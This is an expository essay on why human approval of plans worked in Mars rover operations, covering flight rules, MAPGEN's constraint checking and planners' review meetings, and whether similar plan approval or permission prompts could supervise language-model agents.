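# Why human approval of plans worked in mission operations, and whether it can work for language-model agents

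## How a plan is approved before it is carried out

Plan approval is a person's decision to let a whole plan go ahead before anyone carries out any part of it. Spacecraft teams work this way because their machines are too far away to steer by hand. Military staffs do something similar when a commander signs off an operation before units move. In both fields software may build or check part of the plan, but a person decides whether to use it. AI agents, programs that use a language model to do tasks on a computer, could be supervised the same way, with the agent writing a plan and a person approving it. Whether that would work depends a good deal on why it worked for spacecraft. This section starts with the procedure because "approval" covers several decisions by different people.

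### One day on Mars

In January 2004 NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on opposite sides of Mars. *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009; MER stands for Mars Exploration Rovers) gives the round-trip signal time as 6 to 44 minutes, which is too long to drive a rover by joystick. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in California that ran the mission, therefore sent each rover its commands for a whole sol (a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth) at once.

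The rover sent its data to Earth late in the Martian afternoon and went to sleep, and the team had the Martian night to prepare the next sol's commands. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, gives the time available on the ground during the nominal mission, the first ninety sols, as 19.5 hours. JPL covered it with three partly overlapping ten-hour shifts, one to read the data and recommend activities and two to turn the recommendations into commands. According to *Choosing Mars-Time* (Bass, Wales and Shah, 2004), about 250 people worked on "Mars time", starting 39 minutes later each day. The paper gives 19 hours as the length of the process as first designed. By the start of the extended mission, the process took 8 hours on average.

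Planning began with a review of the rover's batteries and data storage, how the last sol's activities had gone, and new pictures of the ground around it. The scientists then split into theme groups, such as soils and atmosphere, and spent several hours drafting observations. In *Distributed Operations for the Mars Exploration Rover Mission*, Wick, Callas and colleagues describe the meeting that followed, in which the groups ranked their requests, debated them, and fitted the accepted ones to the engineers' budgets for energy, time and data. The resulting list still tended to ask for more than the rover could do. Nobody yet knew more than roughly how much energy, time and data each request would need, and the mission encouraged scientists to ask for too much so that the final plan would leave none of the budget unused.

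The Tactical Activity Planner (tactical planner for short) cut the list down to a workable plan. The planner merged the scientists' requests with engineering needs, such as a heater test, and scheduled each activity. The plan had to stay within the rover's resources and obey the flight rules, which are written limits on how the team may operate a spacecraft. Under one rule, the arm must not move while the rover is driving.

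On earlier missions, people built plans by hand and used software mainly to simulate them and flag broken rules. MAPGEN, the new program on this mission, could also plan, expanding each request into its component activities and adding whatever supporting activities they needed. It enforced the rules during editing, so when the tactical planner dragged one activity along the timeline, the program shifted others to keep the plan legal. On request, it also searched for a place for a chosen observation, changing the existing plan as little as it could, and dropped the observation if the search took more effort than the observation's priority allowed.

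People helped build the plan as well as checking it at the end, and MAPGEN planned only as much as someone asked it to. The tactical planner chose which requests to insert, usually a few at a time, and rarely used the command that planned everything at once, in part because the result was hard to explain to colleagues. The program also could not take account of much of what the scientists cared about. It could keep three pictures of the sky at least thirty minutes apart, but the scientists could not tell it to space them as widely as possible, and no one had managed to encode which cuts would do the least harm. People settled these questions by bargaining. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) mentions scientists trading for more of the rover's time on later sols.

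The next step was the activity plan approval meeting, which Bresina and colleagues call the critical gate for activity plans. The tactical planner presented the finished plan, and scientists and mission specialists criticised it and ideally accepted it, perhaps after minor changes. The tactical planner had to understand the plan well enough to defend it and sign off on its validity. The meeting approved a schedule of activities, such as turning the camera heater on at 8:00 for 25 minutes. The commands that would make the rover carry out these activities came afterwards.

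Writing those commands was a separate job with its own reviews. A group of about ten rover drivers prepared the sequences for driving and for moving the arm. They wrote more than 100 commands per rover on a typical day and sometimes 500, as Maxwell, Cooper and colleagues report in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They compare the job to writing hundreds of lines of low-level code daily when a single bug could lead to the loss of a rover worth some 400 million dollars. At this stage the software mostly checked the drivers' work. One tool compared each command's settings with the permitted values, and another simulated the motion and looked for collisions, such as the arm striking the rover's body. Checks like these can miss a value that is permitted but wrong. A driver once entered 0.1 instead of 1.0 for the speed of an arm movement, which was a permitted value, and the mistake was noticed because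 the simulated arm moved very slowly on the screen. The team also watched an animation of the day's motions together before going through the commands in detail.

In the process Barrett and colleagues recorded in 2009, the team gave three approvals after the meeting to choose the day's activities. First, it approved the master schedule, along with the software's reports on it and a visualisation of the planned motions. It then met again to approve the command sequences. Finally, after a script had combined the sequences and a simulation had tested them for timing errors and flight-rule violations, the team approved the final package for uplink, the sending of commands from Earth to the spacecraft. In the rare cases when the simulation found a violation, people either repaired it or waived the rule.

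The team made many decisions before any of these formal steps. In *My first day roving on Mars*, a blog post from August 2013, a trainee tactical planner on Opportunity describes a shift that was meant to be easy, with the rover driving a couple of metres towards a rock and taking some pictures. The planning tools predicted that the drive would drain the battery dangerously low, so the planners added a morning nap in the sun and, after several versions of the plan, cleared the required level by 0.1 amp-hour. The rover drivers had also noticed that the route straddled a small rock that might catch the instrument arm, so the team studied the simulation from different angles. A scientist on the phone asked whether the rover could lift its arm, but the lead planner said no because the arm bobs about on rough ground. They agreed to stop short of the rock and photograph it. Software predicted the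 battery level, but the team used what they knew about the arm to decide what to do about the rock.

The team for Curiosity, the larger rover that followed in 2012, did more of this work ahead of the day itself. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes three levels of planning. Strategic planning covers weeks or months and sets out how to reach a high-level goal, but is too general for the rover to execute. Supratactical planning produces "look-ahead" plans, typically for a week. These give the daily team a skeleton for each sol, with the main objectives, a rough structure built around the communication windows, and guidelines on energy, time and data. In tactical planning, the daily team checks the state of the rover, fills in the skeleton, and writes and verifies the commands. The day's activities were approved at this level. According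 to NASA JPL's *Science Operations* page, science and engineering both approve the activity plan before it goes on towards commanding, and a chair decides when the scientists cannot agree. They were therefore approving a plan whose outline colleagues had already worked on. This advantage disappeared when new data made the team change course. Staff told Gaines and colleagues that they might then have to start from scratch, and often got less done.

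### Approving an agent's plan, or one of its actions

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An open-ended agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions with general tools, without a fixed list of possible actions. The user states a goal, and the model writes an action, such as an operating system command. A surrounding program runs the command and returns the result to the model as text. The model then uses that result to write the next action, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it. Given a command line and a web browser, such an agent can do roughly what a person could do at the same keyboard, including things nobody anticipated when setting it up.

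A rover plan draws on a much smaller set of possible actions. *COCPIT*, by Deliz, Connell and colleagues, describes the planning software for Perseverance, which landed in 2021. Planners assemble plans from small units called activities. An Activity Dictionary defines each type of activity, including its parameters, its effects on power and data, the heating it needs, and the state the hardware must be in. Planners cannot type in a more convenient power figure, because the software calculates it from the dictionary's formulas. This is a closed domain, a setting in which everything a plan may do is on a list with known effects. Engineers keep refining the dictionary, but the list is fixed for any given plan. An agent with a command line has no such list. One line of text can rename a file or erase a disk, and its effect depends on what is on the machine.

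A person supervising a language-model agent may have to approve a whole plan or a single action. Suppose a small charity asks an agent to move its donor records into a new database. The agent lists the steps (back up the records, create the new database, copy everything across, compare the totals, switch the website over, delete the old copy) and waits. If the director reads the list and tells it to go ahead, that is plan approval. The agent could instead start work at once and, partway through, show the director the exact command that would delete the old database, with buttons to allow or deny it. That is a permission prompt, a request that a person allow one action, such as running a command.

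The director can judge the order and purpose of the work from the plan. She can object, for example, that nobody should delete the old copy for a month. But a step such as "copy everything across" leaves the agent to choose the commands later, depending on what it finds. A permission prompt shows the exact command, but its place in the whole job may be hard to see, and by then half the job is done. The rover teams approved the schedule, then examined the full set of commands that implemented it before sending them to Mars. Those commands left some choices open, since a sequence could branch on conditions and some commands let the rover find its own way around obstacles, but everything the rover did followed from commands that people had already inspected.

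### Four conditions and four explanations

The rover teams worked under four conditions that a person approving an agent's work may not have. The closed domain is one. Another is a set of limits written in advance, precisely enough that a person or a program can tell whether a plan breaks them. Flight rules are the standard example.

Mission operations moved slowly, so teams made few plans and spent hours on each. Aghevli and colleagues count nearly two thousand plans for the two rovers together in a little over two years, or two to three a day, with a full team working on them. An agent can write a plan in under a minute and may interrupt its user with prompts all afternoon.

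Finally, expert reviewers know the machine and its surroundings well enough to object to a plan that breaks no rule, as the drivers did with the rock. The charity's director may know nothing about databases, which could be why she turned to an agent.

The missions met all of these conditions at once, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. The engineers who wrote about the rovers mostly described what they did rather than why approval worked. Bresina and colleagues come closest to giving a reason when they explain why the tactical planner had to understand the plan. The other explanations are inferences from the record, and more than one may be true.

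- Written rules in a closed domain had already weeded out most bad plans before anyone met to approve them, in which case approval of agents' plans will be dependable only where someone can list what the agent may do and write limits that a program can check.
- The reviewers, or at least the person defending the plan, had helped to build it, in which case a user who receives a finished plan from an agent will judge it poorly, and one who drafts the plan with the agent will do better.
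- Plans were few, slow and familiar, in which case people will catch less as agents send them more requests and take on stranger tasks.
- Other safeguards, such as onboard software that puts a spacecraft in trouble into a safe state, caught what the reviewers missed, in which case the same approval step will let through more harm when the agent has no such backstop behind it.

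## The case that written rules made approval work

The first of the four explanations is that written rules made approval dependable. Software determined whether a plan followed the rules before it reached the approval meeting, so nobody there had to search a crowded timeline for an arm movement that overlapped a drive by two minutes. They only had to judge whether the plan was wise, for example whether it made good use of the day or whether that day's terrain called for more caution.

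Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, who built the software, make a narrower claim in *MAPGEN*. They credit the software's enforcement of flight rules and its help in generating plans with letting engineers build more complex plans that achieved more science in less time. This is the developers' own judgement, and it concerns productivity. The idea that the rules also made approval dependable is an inference from how the software worked.

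### From a written rule to a program

A flight rule begins as an entry in a table. *Checking Flight Rules with TraceContract* (Barringer, Havelund and colleagues) prints one that requires operators to turn on a radio amplifier 300 seconds before the transmitter. The entry gives the reason (the amplifier needs that long to warm up) and lists the procedures and software that apply the rule. It also puts the rule in severity class B, which means that a violation would mean losing data the mission needs for full success but not for minimum success. The list of flight rules for Spirit and Opportunity was so long that *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) left it out.

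Barringer and colleagues collected eight rules from three lunar missions, and most of them concern the order or timing of commands. Under one, a spacecraft may not fire its main thrusters while holding a very precise pointing. Under another, operators may not schedule more than five commands in any one second. A program can check rules like these by reading down the command list and tracking the state the spacecraft should be in. It could not check "never point an instrument into the sun" this way, because the order of the commands doesn't show where the instrument is pointing. Barringer and colleagues suggest using a simulator for that.

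NASA used such a checker throughout the seven-month flight of LADEE, a spacecraft that studied the Moon's thin atmosphere until April 2014. Kurklu and Havelund (2020) report in *A Flight Rule Checker for the LADEE Lunar Spacecraft* that they programmed 37 rules, of which operators actively used 31. LADEE's command sequences ran to tens or hundreds of commands with no loops or branches, so the checker had only one course of events to examine. The rover drivers' sequences were harder to check completely because they could branch depending on what the rover encountered.

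### How MAPGEN decided whether a plan was legal

The planning program for Spirit and Opportunity worked with activities, which are one level above commands. It relied on a domain model, a formal description of the actions a planner may use, their effects and their limits. For reasoning it used EUROPA, a planning framework built at NASA's Ames Research Center, and for its editing screen it used APGEN, a plan editor that JPL already used on other spacecraft.

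EUROPA treats an activity as an interval of time whose start and end are unknown numbers linked by constraints. If a camera heater has to run for 25 minutes, the constraint is that the end minus the start equals 25, and the start can stay unknown until something else fixes it.

Bresina and colleagues sort these constraints by where they come from. Model constraints are part of the domain model and apply every day; for example, a drive needs the rover's computer to be on. Daily constraints come from what people want in a particular plan, such as finishing the drive to a certain rock by 13:30. Expedient constraints are choices the software makes to satisfy a rule. The flight rule against moving the arm during a drive doesn't specify which comes first, so MAPGEN picks an order and treats it as a constraint on the rest of the plan.

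When each constraint limits the gap between two moments, the moments and constraints form a simple temporal network. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991) describe how to test whether such a network has a solution in *Temporal constraint networks*. In an invented example of the test, the team has a window from 8:00 to 10:00 on a Mars morning for a panorama, a drive and some arm work. Let *h*, *p*, *d* and *a* be the starting times of the heater, the panorama, the drive and the arm work, in minutes after 8:00. None can be negative.

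| Constraint | Kind | As an inequality |
|---|---|---|
| The heater runs for 25 minutes before the panorama | Model | *p* − *h* ≥ 25 |
| The panorama takes 30 minutes and comes before the drive | Daily | *d* − *p* ≥ 30 |
| The drive takes 60 minutes and ends by 10:00 | Daily | *d* + 60 ≤ 120 |
| The arm work takes 40 minutes and ends by 10:00 | Daily | *a* + 40 ≤ 120 |
| The arm never moves during the drive | Model (flight rule) | *a* + 40 ≤ *d*, or *d* + 60 ≤ *a* |

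If the heater starts at 8:00, the panorama can start at 8:25 and the drive at 8:55. The drive has to start by 9:00 to finish in time, so the plan has five minutes to spare. Arm work after the drive could not begin before 9:55 and would end at 10:35, outside the window. The arm work therefore has to come first, while the heater and camera are running, and start by 8:20. The software adds *a* + 40 ≤ *d* as an expedient constraint. If everything starts as early as possible, the drive ends at 9:55.

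Now suppose the scientists want a 40-minute panorama. The drive then can't start before 9:05 but must start by 9:00, so no plan can meet both constraints. Rearranging the arm work doesn't help, because the arm isn't involved in the conflict.

Most people could find that conflict with a pencil, but not in a plan with hundreds of constraints, so the software needs a general method. The conflict comes from four inequalities, *d* ≤ 60, *p* − *d* ≤ −40, *h* − *p* ≤ −25 and −*h* ≤ 0. Adding them cancels everything on the left and leaves 0 ≤ −5, which is impossible. Dechter and colleagues draw each inequality as an arrow between two moments, labelled with the number of minutes. A loop of arrows whose numbers add up to less than zero is the same kind of contradiction, and the constraints have a solution if and only if there is no such loop. With the 30-minute panorama, the loop in this example adds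 up to +5, which is the five minutes to spare.

The shortest routes through the arrows also give the earliest and latest possible times for each moment. In the original example, the drive can start at any time from 8:55 to 9:00. Whichever time the tactical planner picks, the software can complete the rest of the schedule around it. A standard algorithm does all this quickly enough for a program to update the network while somebody edits the plan.

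Either-or rules make the problem harder. The arm and the drive can go in either order, and ten such pairs could give as many as 1,024 combinations, each a separate network. MAPGEN limited the effort it spent on each observation, so it did not try them all. Its plans still satisfied every timing constraint in its model, but an observation it dropped might have fit.

The network did not include energy, which APGEN calculated by simulating the schedule. In the routine Barrett and colleagues describe, staff checked the predicted levels, then deleted or shortened science activities until the levels were acceptable.

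### Reporting violations and preventing them

APGEN could check rules automatically, but only passively. In *MAPGEN Planner*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. A passive checker lets the user put the picture anywhere and reports a violation afterwards. The user then moves the picture by hand and checks again. MAPGEN enforced the constraint actively, so when a user dragged the picture to the right, it stopped at the end of its allowed period.

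In the invented morning, suppose the tactical planner drags the arm work from 8:00 to 8:18. The arm work now ends at 8:58, so MAPGEN moves the drive from 8:55 to 8:58. The planner can't drag the arm work past 8:20, because the drive can't start any later. To put the arm work after the drive, the planner would need what the developers called a super-move, which temporarily drops the order the software chose and searches for a plan with the activity near its new place. If the search fails, as it would here, the plan stays as it was.

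Active enforcement saved a lot of moving and rechecking, but it may not have mattered for the people approving the finished plan. If a passive checker reports every violation and somebody fixes them all, the plan is as legal as one that MAPGEN built. LADEE's checker was passive, and so were the tools on earlier missions. If written rules made approval work, it was mainly because a program could check them, and much less because it enforced them during editing.

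The missions also checked some rules more than once. Tech Briefs reported in 2005 that the rover drivers' software checked command sequences for rule violations and could rehearse a sequence using modules of the rover's flight code. In a 2001 design that Hayden and Tumer reproduce, the onboard software rejects an arm command that arrives during a drive.

There is decent evidence that the software did work that people could not have done in the time available. When MAPGEN failed to fit an activity into a plan, the explanation could involve hundreds of constraints. Bresina and colleagues thought it impractical to expect a hurried tactical planner even to read it, and were working on a way to shorten these explanations about tenfold. Barrett and colleagues report that by 2009 the final simulation before uplink rarely found a violation, as one would expect if the rules had already removed the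 illegal plans. But a team with five years' practice might also have made few illegal plans, and the record isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

### Legal plans that nobody wanted

The tactical planners rarely let MAPGEN plan everything at once, partly because the resulting plans were hard to explain. These plans were also often worse by standards that the model did not include, although they were legal and held nearly as many observations as possible.

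Some of the missing standards were simple preferences, like the scientists' wish to space their sky pictures widely. The model could include a minimum battery level, but not the wish to finish the day comfortably above it. Other standards concerned the plan as a whole, such as whether its energy use over the day followed an acceptable pattern or how hard the plan would be to turn into commands. Bresina and colleagues considered it infeasible to write all these standards down formally and use them well.

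The invented morning has the same problem. The rules allow arm work to start at 8:00 or 8:20. If the arm runs ten minutes late, the drive still fits in the window after an 8:00 start but not after an 8:20 start. An experienced person would choose 8:00 without much thought, but the consistency test passes both plans.

A defender of the rules explanation can accept this point, since that explanation already leaves questions of wisdom to people, but the point limits how much the rules can explain. The rules removed bad plans that somebody had foreseen and could rule out with a hard limit. The 2013 plan to drive Opportunity over the small rock on its route broke no rule. If most of the plans that would have harmed a rover were like that one, the rules were useful mainly because they gave people time to look for such problems.

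### Breaking a rule on purpose

Mission teams sometimes broke a flight rule deliberately, although software planners usually treat flight rules as ones a valid plan can never break. Barrett and colleagues describe formal waivers, which teams could grant under limited conditions. For example, analysis might show that the rule did not apply in the circumstances, or the spacecraft might already be in danger and breaking the rule might reduce the danger. Hayden and Tumer report that at JPL the manager of the operations team approves any waivers.

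This was awkward for a program that always kept its plan consistent. EUROPA could not work out the consequences of changes in a plan that contained a violation. Aghevli and colleagues, who were designing planning software for the next Mars missions, point out that the plan a team wants may conflict with the model because people have authorised an exception while negotiating. MAPGEN's users sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while they rearranged a plan. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on but never got the chance to build it.

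The later software gave people much more control. It listed the violations in a plan, tried to explain them, and repaired them only when the user selected "Fix Violations", and the user could undo the repair. Staff could also switch off individual flight rules, or have the software report violations without preventing them. After two years of active enforcement on Mars, its developers had moved some way back towards passive checking. Aghevli and colleagues explain that teams modify or relax rules in special circumstances, people find bugs in the model, and users find it disconcerting when activities jump around for no apparent reason.

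Waivers are consistent with the case for written rules, and in one way they support it. A team with no rule might move the arm at a bad moment because nobody had thought about it, whereas waiving a rule requires somebody to decide on an exception and a manager to agree. Recording the reason for a rule also helps engineers judge when to waive it. An engineer who knows that the 300 seconds are for warming up the amplifier can tell that the rule has no purpose if the amplifier is already warm. But once the team has waived a rule, the software offers no protection on that point, and the approval is only as reliable as the judgement of the people who made the exception.

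### What a passed check proves

A passed check proves that the plan complies with the rules in the program, given the starting conditions someone entered. It doesn't prove that the rules are the right ones, that the program expresses them correctly, or that the rover will behave as the model predicts.

If the air on the invented morning is unusually cold and the heater really needs 35 minutes, then heating, panorama and drive would take 125 minutes, which is too long for the window. The model still lists 25 minutes for heating, so the test finds a solution with five minutes to spare, and the plan will fail even though the arithmetic is right. A model can also overestimate a duration. If the 40-minute panorama would really take 30, the software rejects a good plan.

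Wrongly blocked plans are easier to find than wrongly passed ones. When software blocks a plan that people believe is safe, somebody complains, and the team may discover the bug or waive the rule. If it passes a plan it should have blocked, the mistake may go unnoticed until the rover carries out the plan. Planners' complaints about their tools are therefore a poor guide to how many dangerous gaps the model has.

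The models were sometimes wrong. For Spirit and Opportunity, mission staff wrote an Activity Dictionary, as Perseverance's team did later, and a planning expert used it to write MAPGEN's model by hand. Aghevli and colleagues say that the model was often out of step with the dictionary and with the other tools, which had their own models. For Curiosity, they planned to generate the model automatically from the dictionary. This would keep the two in agreement, but it would also copy any error in the dictionary into the model. They add that even with a better process, there isn't time during a day's planning to correct the model whenever operators learn something new about the rover.

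People filled some of the gaps by hand. After MAPGEN produced a schedule, staff copied it into a spreadsheet and added commands to deal with things MAPGEN didn't model. Barrett and colleagues say the team added new commands as the rovers aged and it found ways to work around their faults. Perseverance, which has a planner on board, has needed similar workarounds. In slides on the planner's introduction, JPL engineers describe having to make the rover stay awake across several activities, which was unnatural for the planner, to keep its force sensing accurate and avoid damaging hardware.

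People can also make mistakes when turning a written rule into code. Usually a systems engineer writes the rule in prose, a programmer translates it, and both check the result. Barringer and colleagues print about forty lines of example code for the rule against firing the main thrusters during precise pointing. As printed, the loop that reads the commands stops one short of the end of the list. Unless the list always ends with something harmless, the program would miss a forbidden firing at the end and report that all tests had passed. The authors use the example to show how clumsy such code is, and propose a notation closer to the wording of the rule, which an engineer could read and check.

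LADEE's checker also needed the spacecraft's expected starting state, which an operator entered along with a choice of which rules to run. One of the rules that Barringer and colleagues collected forbids switching on an instrument when any of its temperature sensors reads below −20 °C. A program cannot check that rule from the commands alone because it also needs the temperature. If the operator entered the wrong state or left out a rule, the checker could report no violations in a sequence that broke the rules.

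Sometimes the limit itself is wrong. Hayden and Tumer list the case of NEAR, a spacecraft that was firing its engine to go into orbit around the asteroid Eros. Engineers had set the onboard software's safety limit on sideways acceleration too low for the design. The normal jolt of the engine starting exceeded the limit, and the software stopped the burn as instructed. The script for handling a stopped burn was missing a command, and the spacecraft began to tumble, firing its thrusters thousands of times and wasting fuel.

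To find an error like that beforehand, somebody has to compare the rule with something outside the model, such as a test of the engine or their own knowledge of how the machine behaves. The rover team caught the mistyped arm speed this way after it had passed the range check.

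## The case that reviewers could approve because they had helped build the plan

Someone has to judge whatever the rules don't cover, and that person needs to know the plan well. On the Spirit and Opportunity missions, the tactical planner who defended the plan at the approval meeting had usually spent the preceding hours building it in MAPGEN. That work may have given the planner the knowledge needed to judge the plan.

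MAPGEN's developers come close to this view. They ruled out the usual way of running a planning program, in which an operator loads the goals and waits for a complete plan, because the work needed people's knowledge of mission planning and science. Early user tests also showed that plans built by the software alone were too hard for people to analyse, especially under time pressure. Bresina and colleagues write that the tactical planners preferred to build the plan in "small, understandable chunks" because they had to understand it, defend it and sign off on it.

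This is a claim about what one person understood. The developers don't say that planners who built their plans also caught more of the faults in them.

### Why planners avoided "plan all"

MAPGEN had a separate window, called the hopper, for requests that were not yet in the plan. The "plan all" command took everything in the hopper and searched for a plan that achieved as much science as possible.

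The tactical planners rarely used "plan all", because its plans were hard to explain and often failed to satisfy preferences that the model omitted. Bresina and colleagues said the plans were hard to explain because their structure tended not to be intuitive. Only the first reason supports the idea that a reviewer needs to have helped with the plan. If missing preferences were the real problem, a fuller model would have solved it, and planners might then have accepted finished plans. The record doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

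Instead, the planners used "plan selected goals". They picked a few requests from the hopper, and the software inserted them wherever all the constraints still held. For finer control, they could choose one activity and a rough time, and the software looked for a plan that met the constraints and put the activity as near to that time as possible. They could also send an activity back to the hopper, or pin it so that the software couldn't move it. Because they worked in steps, they had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which must have helped as a deadline approached.

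According to the developers, repeated small insertions produced a result similar to that of "plan all", but users found them more intuitive, partly because they could adjust and understand each intermediate plan. If the two methods produced much the same plan, the advantage must have come from what the planner saw along the way. But that is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the automatic plans lacked an intuitive structure, which is a fault in the plans themselves. Perhaps the developers meant only that the plans contained a similar number of observations.

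Users of language-model agents may receive plans they had no part in making. If reviewers understand a plan because they helped build it, these users are at a disadvantage however well the agent writes. But if understanding comes from the plan's structure, an agent could help them a good deal by arranging its plans the way people do.

### Keeping the plan recognisable

Building the plan in steps would have helped little if each new step had rearranged the earlier ones. The constraints usually allowed an activity to start at a range of times, so the software had to choose which version of the plan to display. It chose the version closest to a reference schedule, which it kept updating to match what the user last had on the screen.

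*Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) describes the procedure. The program goes through the start and end times one at a time. It keeps the old time if that is still allowed. If the old time is now too early, the program moves it to the earliest allowed time, and if it is too late, to the latest. The program then works out how that choice limits the remaining times before moving to the next.

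In the same invented morning, the tactical planner has dragged the arm work to 8:18, and the drive is at 8:58. The scientists now ask for a panorama of 34 minutes instead of 30. It starts at 8:25 and ends at 8:59, so the drive moves one minute later and the arm work stays at 8:18. A program that started everything as early as possible would have moved the arm work back to 8:00, undoing the planner's choice.

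Bresina and colleagues regard keeping close to the existing plan as the key to making the automation feel natural. It probably helped with review too, since a planner who had already looked over the afternoon could add a picture to the morning and expect the afternoon to stay much the same. Some users wanted a firmer guarantee and asked for a way to stop the software from changing a chosen part of the plan. The developers left that for later work.

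### Explanations too long to read

The drawback of working in steps was that each step inherited the choices made earlier. An observation could fail to fit because of an order that the software had picked more or less arbitrarily an hour before. The tactical planner then needed to know what was in the way, and the software gave a "nogood", a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold together, so that removing any one of them removes the contradiction. The four inequalities that ruled out a 40-minute panorama on the invented morning form a nogood. A patient reader can follow those four, but could hardly follow the nogoods from real operations, which had hundreds of constraints.

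Bresina and Morris give a smaller example from a real planning problem on the mission. A tactical planner wanted to add a reading with the alpha particle X-ray spectrometer, an instrument on the rover's arm that detects the chemical elements in rock. The scientists required this reading to come before a second one of the same kind, which had to come before work with the Mössbauer spectrometer, an instrument that identifies iron-bearing minerals. The software had already ordered the plan so that the rover would switch on the Mössbauer before a radio session with an orbiter.

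The two X-ray readings needed 8 hours 39 minutes and 8 hours 11 minutes. Starting the Mössbauer and leaving a gap before the radio session needed another 11 minutes. That makes about 17 hours of work, but the radio session began about twelve and a half hours after the start of the plan.

The conflict is easy to grasp in that form, but the original nogood had 49 links. The software calculated the length of each reading from its parts (moving the arm, switching the instrument on, collecting data, switching it off) and listed every part. It also recorded its ordering decisions between these parts rather than between the activities the planner thought in. A simplified model of the rover's activities cut the list to 30 links, and merging neighbouring links from the same source cut it to nine. Such merging accounts for the roughly tenfold shortening of the mission's original nogoods, but it would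 still leave dozens of links in the longest ones.

Bresina and Morris then had the program turn the nine links into two sentences. One gave the earliest time the second X-ray reading could start if the new reading was to fit. The other explained that it could not start that late because the software had put the Mössbauer before the radio session. The program also recommended taking the Mössbauer work out of the plan, inserting the new reading and then putting the Mössbauer work back. This succeeded. The Mössbauer work went in after the radio session, the X-ray readings could apparently continue while the radio was in use, and nothing was lost from the plan.

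All this happened after the rovers' first ninety sols, in a stand-alone copy of MAPGEN. During the mission itself, the tactical planners found nogoods useful when they edited the scientists' constraints, where the lists were short. Only the developers read the nogoods that came up during plan building, and they read them to debug the software. Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations the clearest lesson from their observations, and think better explanations would also have helped greatly in training.

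Tactical planners defended their plans at the approval meeting with almost no help from the software in explaining them, which is decent evidence that their understanding came from doing the work. They knew the program's decisions less well than their own. MAPGEN's screen didn't show the orderings that the software had chosen, and planners were often puzzled when these blocked a new activity.

The explanation needs only two sentences because it covers just the software's hidden orderings. Bresina and Morris expect the planner to have the other constraints in mind already. A reviewer seeing the plan for the first time would need a longer explanation.

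### The planner as an adviser

While the developers supported the rovers' first ninety sols, human-computer interaction specialists from NASA's Ames Research Center studied the operation. They wanted to know how people and software worked as a whole to produce each day's plan. They later built a prototype of a replacement and tested it with users before the engineers wrote the final version. Aghevli and colleagues report that the study and the comments of mission staff both led to the conclusion that users needed almost complete control over where activities went and needed to know why the software had done something.

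The replacement, SPIFe, was used for the Phoenix lander and Curiosity, and it repaired plans only on request. In SPIFe the person builds the plan and the automated planner advises. SPIFe marks every activity that a repair has moved and shows what changed, so the user can decide whether to undo the repair. The planner may suggest new activities or constraints but does not create them. Aghevli and colleagues defend letting a plan break planning rules for a while because people can then build and repair, bit by bit, a plan they understand and can explain. They think a team must widely understand why a plan looks the way it does before committing to it.

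Phoenix's managers were wary of the automated planner even as an adviser. They first left it out, partly because the budget was tight and partly because they thought it risky, and when they did accept it, they used it mainly to check and repair timing. The design later spread beyond Mars missions. *Evolving from Planning and Scheduling to Real-Time Operations Support*, by Marquez, Ludowise and colleagues, describes versions of SPIFe for operations in which people rather than robots carry out the plan.

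Planners may also have neglected "plan all" because MAPGEN had a poor interface. McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera (2006), who all worked on its replacement, SPIFe, present the change in *The design of efficient ground software tools* as a case in which too little attention to human-computer interaction had held back sound technology. If they are right, planners might have been able to work with automatic plans in a better interface. SPIFe's adoption doesn't show whether they are right, because it changed the interface and gave users more control at the same time.

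### Evidence from the people who built the tools

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people who built MAPGEN or its successor. They were in a good position to watch the planners, and their report that users ignored the most ambitious command is probably true, since it was unwelcome news about their own software. Their account of why users ignored it is less well supported. They give no count of how often anyone used "plan all", and they describe no trial in which some planners defended the software's plans and others defended their own, with known faults planted in both. Bresina and Morris wanted to run a user study of their explanations, but the few users were busy running missions.

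Smith (2012) worked at the same NASA centre as MAPGEN's developers but was not one of them. In *Planning as an Iterative Process*, Smith calls the incremental approach "quite successful" but thinks it leaves much of the power of automated planning unused. Smith says the scientists start the day without a clear idea of what is achievable or how much they value each goal, and find out by proposing options and looking at them. Smith would therefore bring the software in earlier and have it produce several quite different plans for the scientists to compare and amend.

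That would only work if the software could answer questions about its plans. Smith lists some that scientists would ask, such as why one activity comes before another, what would happen if an activity were delayed until 4 pm, and why the plan left out their observation. Smith found surprisingly little research on how a program might answer them. At the rovers' approval meetings, the tactical planner was the person best placed to answer.

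The evidence hardest to reconcile with this explanation comes from the later years of the mission. Barrett and colleagues, none of whom appear on the list of MAPGEN's team, describe how the work had changed by 2009. Somebody now prepared a "skeleton plan" in a spreadsheet, often in under fifteen minutes, with blocks of time for communication and science, and the scientists chose observations to fit the blocks. Activity planning, which had once taken up to four hours for a single sol, now often took less than 45 minutes for as many as three. Most of the time, the work in MAPGEN had become "a simple plan inspection process". The tactical planner was assembling much less than in 2004, yet the team was still approving plans and operating both rovers.

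A defender can answer that people had still decided the shape of the plan in the spreadsheet, before MAPGEN filled in details such as heaters and computer time. That seems right, but it changes the explanation. Approval would then have worked because people had settled the plan's outline in a form everyone could follow, and a reviewer could do that without placing each activity. Five years of practice had also made the plans familiar, which could separately account for much of the success.

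### Builders as reviewers of their own work

People who build a plan may not be the best people to find fault with it. A planner who believed a heater needs 25 minutes when writing the plan will still believe it when checking the plan. Someone who has to defend a plan in front of colleagues also has a motive to stop looking for problems.

The usual reply is that scientists and mission specialists also reviewed the tactical planner's work, criticising the plan at the approval meeting. According to Smith, the earlier meeting that chose the day's goals included geologists, atmospheric scientists and biologists, as well as engineers who specialised in particular instruments, driving, the arm, heat, power, communications or software. People like these could raise objections that the planner had never considered.

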